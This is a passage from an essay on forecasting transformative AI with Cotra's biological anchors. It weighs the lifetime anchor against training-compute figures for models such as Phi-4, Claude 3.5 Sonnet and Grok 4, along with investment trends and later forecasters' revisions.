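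Whether to count the teacher's computation depends on the question. Generating the training text takes little computation. A teacher that uses 10^11 parameters per token would perform about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to write 400 billion tokens, roughly the amount of synthetic text Microsoft prepared for Phi-4. This is a tenth of the computation used to train Phi-4. Training the teacher takes far more. If it took as much computation as training GPT-4, including it would raise Phi-4's total from less than one childhood to more than 20.

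A child also learns from people whose own education isn't counted in the 10^24 FLOP figure. If a distilled model's teacher is left out in the same way, a model that broadly matched people after 10^23 FLOP of training would refute the 10^24 minimum. But the teacher has to exist first, so a forecaster who wants to know when the first human-level system will arrive has to count the teacher's compute too. A distilled model could therefore show that 10^24 FLOP is too high a minimum for later models, while leaving open whether the first one could have been trained with less.

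Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic did not use a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore a clearer example of what a developer can do without a stronger teacher model, but training it probably took between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the floor.

Steady progress may threaten the floor more than any current model does. At threefold progress a year, performance that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take less than 10^24 in a little over six years. Cotra's model didn't allow for this because it capped improvement at a hundredfold, which would leave the lifetime requirement at 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred childhoods, even in 2100. If the threefold rate is right and applies to transformative models, developers used up that allowance in a little over four years. Progress must have a limit, but nobody has shown that it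 matches the efficiency of a brain.

### Why the market argument has weakened

Cotra could argue in 2020, but not now, that rich companies had not tried training runs of this size and that AI companies were worth far too little for the lifetime hypothesis to be true.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending $10 billion once seemed beyond any AI company. At 2020 prices, it would have paid for the lifetime hypothesis's original median compute estimate, and computation has become cheaper since. Anthropic uses much of this capacity to serve customers, so it can't put all of it into one training run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

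If low investment was evidence against cheap transformative AI, then high investment is some evidence for it, though not strong evidence, because investors could be paying for useful products that never transform the economy. The results of training runs are more informative than investment levels, and developers have now tried much of the range between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

Her argument still holds for cheap runs that use well-known methods. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on 1,920 chips for three weeks, which would cost about $2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Thousands of companies and universities could pay that, so if a published method could produce a human-level system with 10^24 FLOP, somebody would probably have discovered it by now.

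### How later forecasters use the anchor

Forecasters since Cotra have mostly kept her method of comparing available computation with required computation, and have paid little attention to childhood. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox changed the growth rates but not the biological estimates. Kokotajlo has said that he replaced the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he believed and got a median of about 2030.

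Alexander explains that the choice of anchors made little difference because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. A model that uses only the anchor for a brain-sized network with feedback over hours or days gives almost the same dates as Cotra's weighted average. The lifetime anchor had a weight of 5 per cent and mainly affected the estimated chance of very early success.

He also uses METR's results to narrow the range of horizons. He rules out the shortest horizon because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. He thinks horizons of years are unnecessary because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. He moves a little too quickly from task length to Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model might learn mostly from feedback on single tokens and still complete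 tasks that last for hours.

Karnofsky valued the anchors as bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. In 2020, the lifetime anchor marked the earliest plausible date, but it can't do that for a forecast made in 2026, because the largest training runs have already passed its median. Cotra's next-highest estimate, for a neural network with a short wait for feedback, is about 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year from Grok 4's 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, developers will reach that estimate in 2027.
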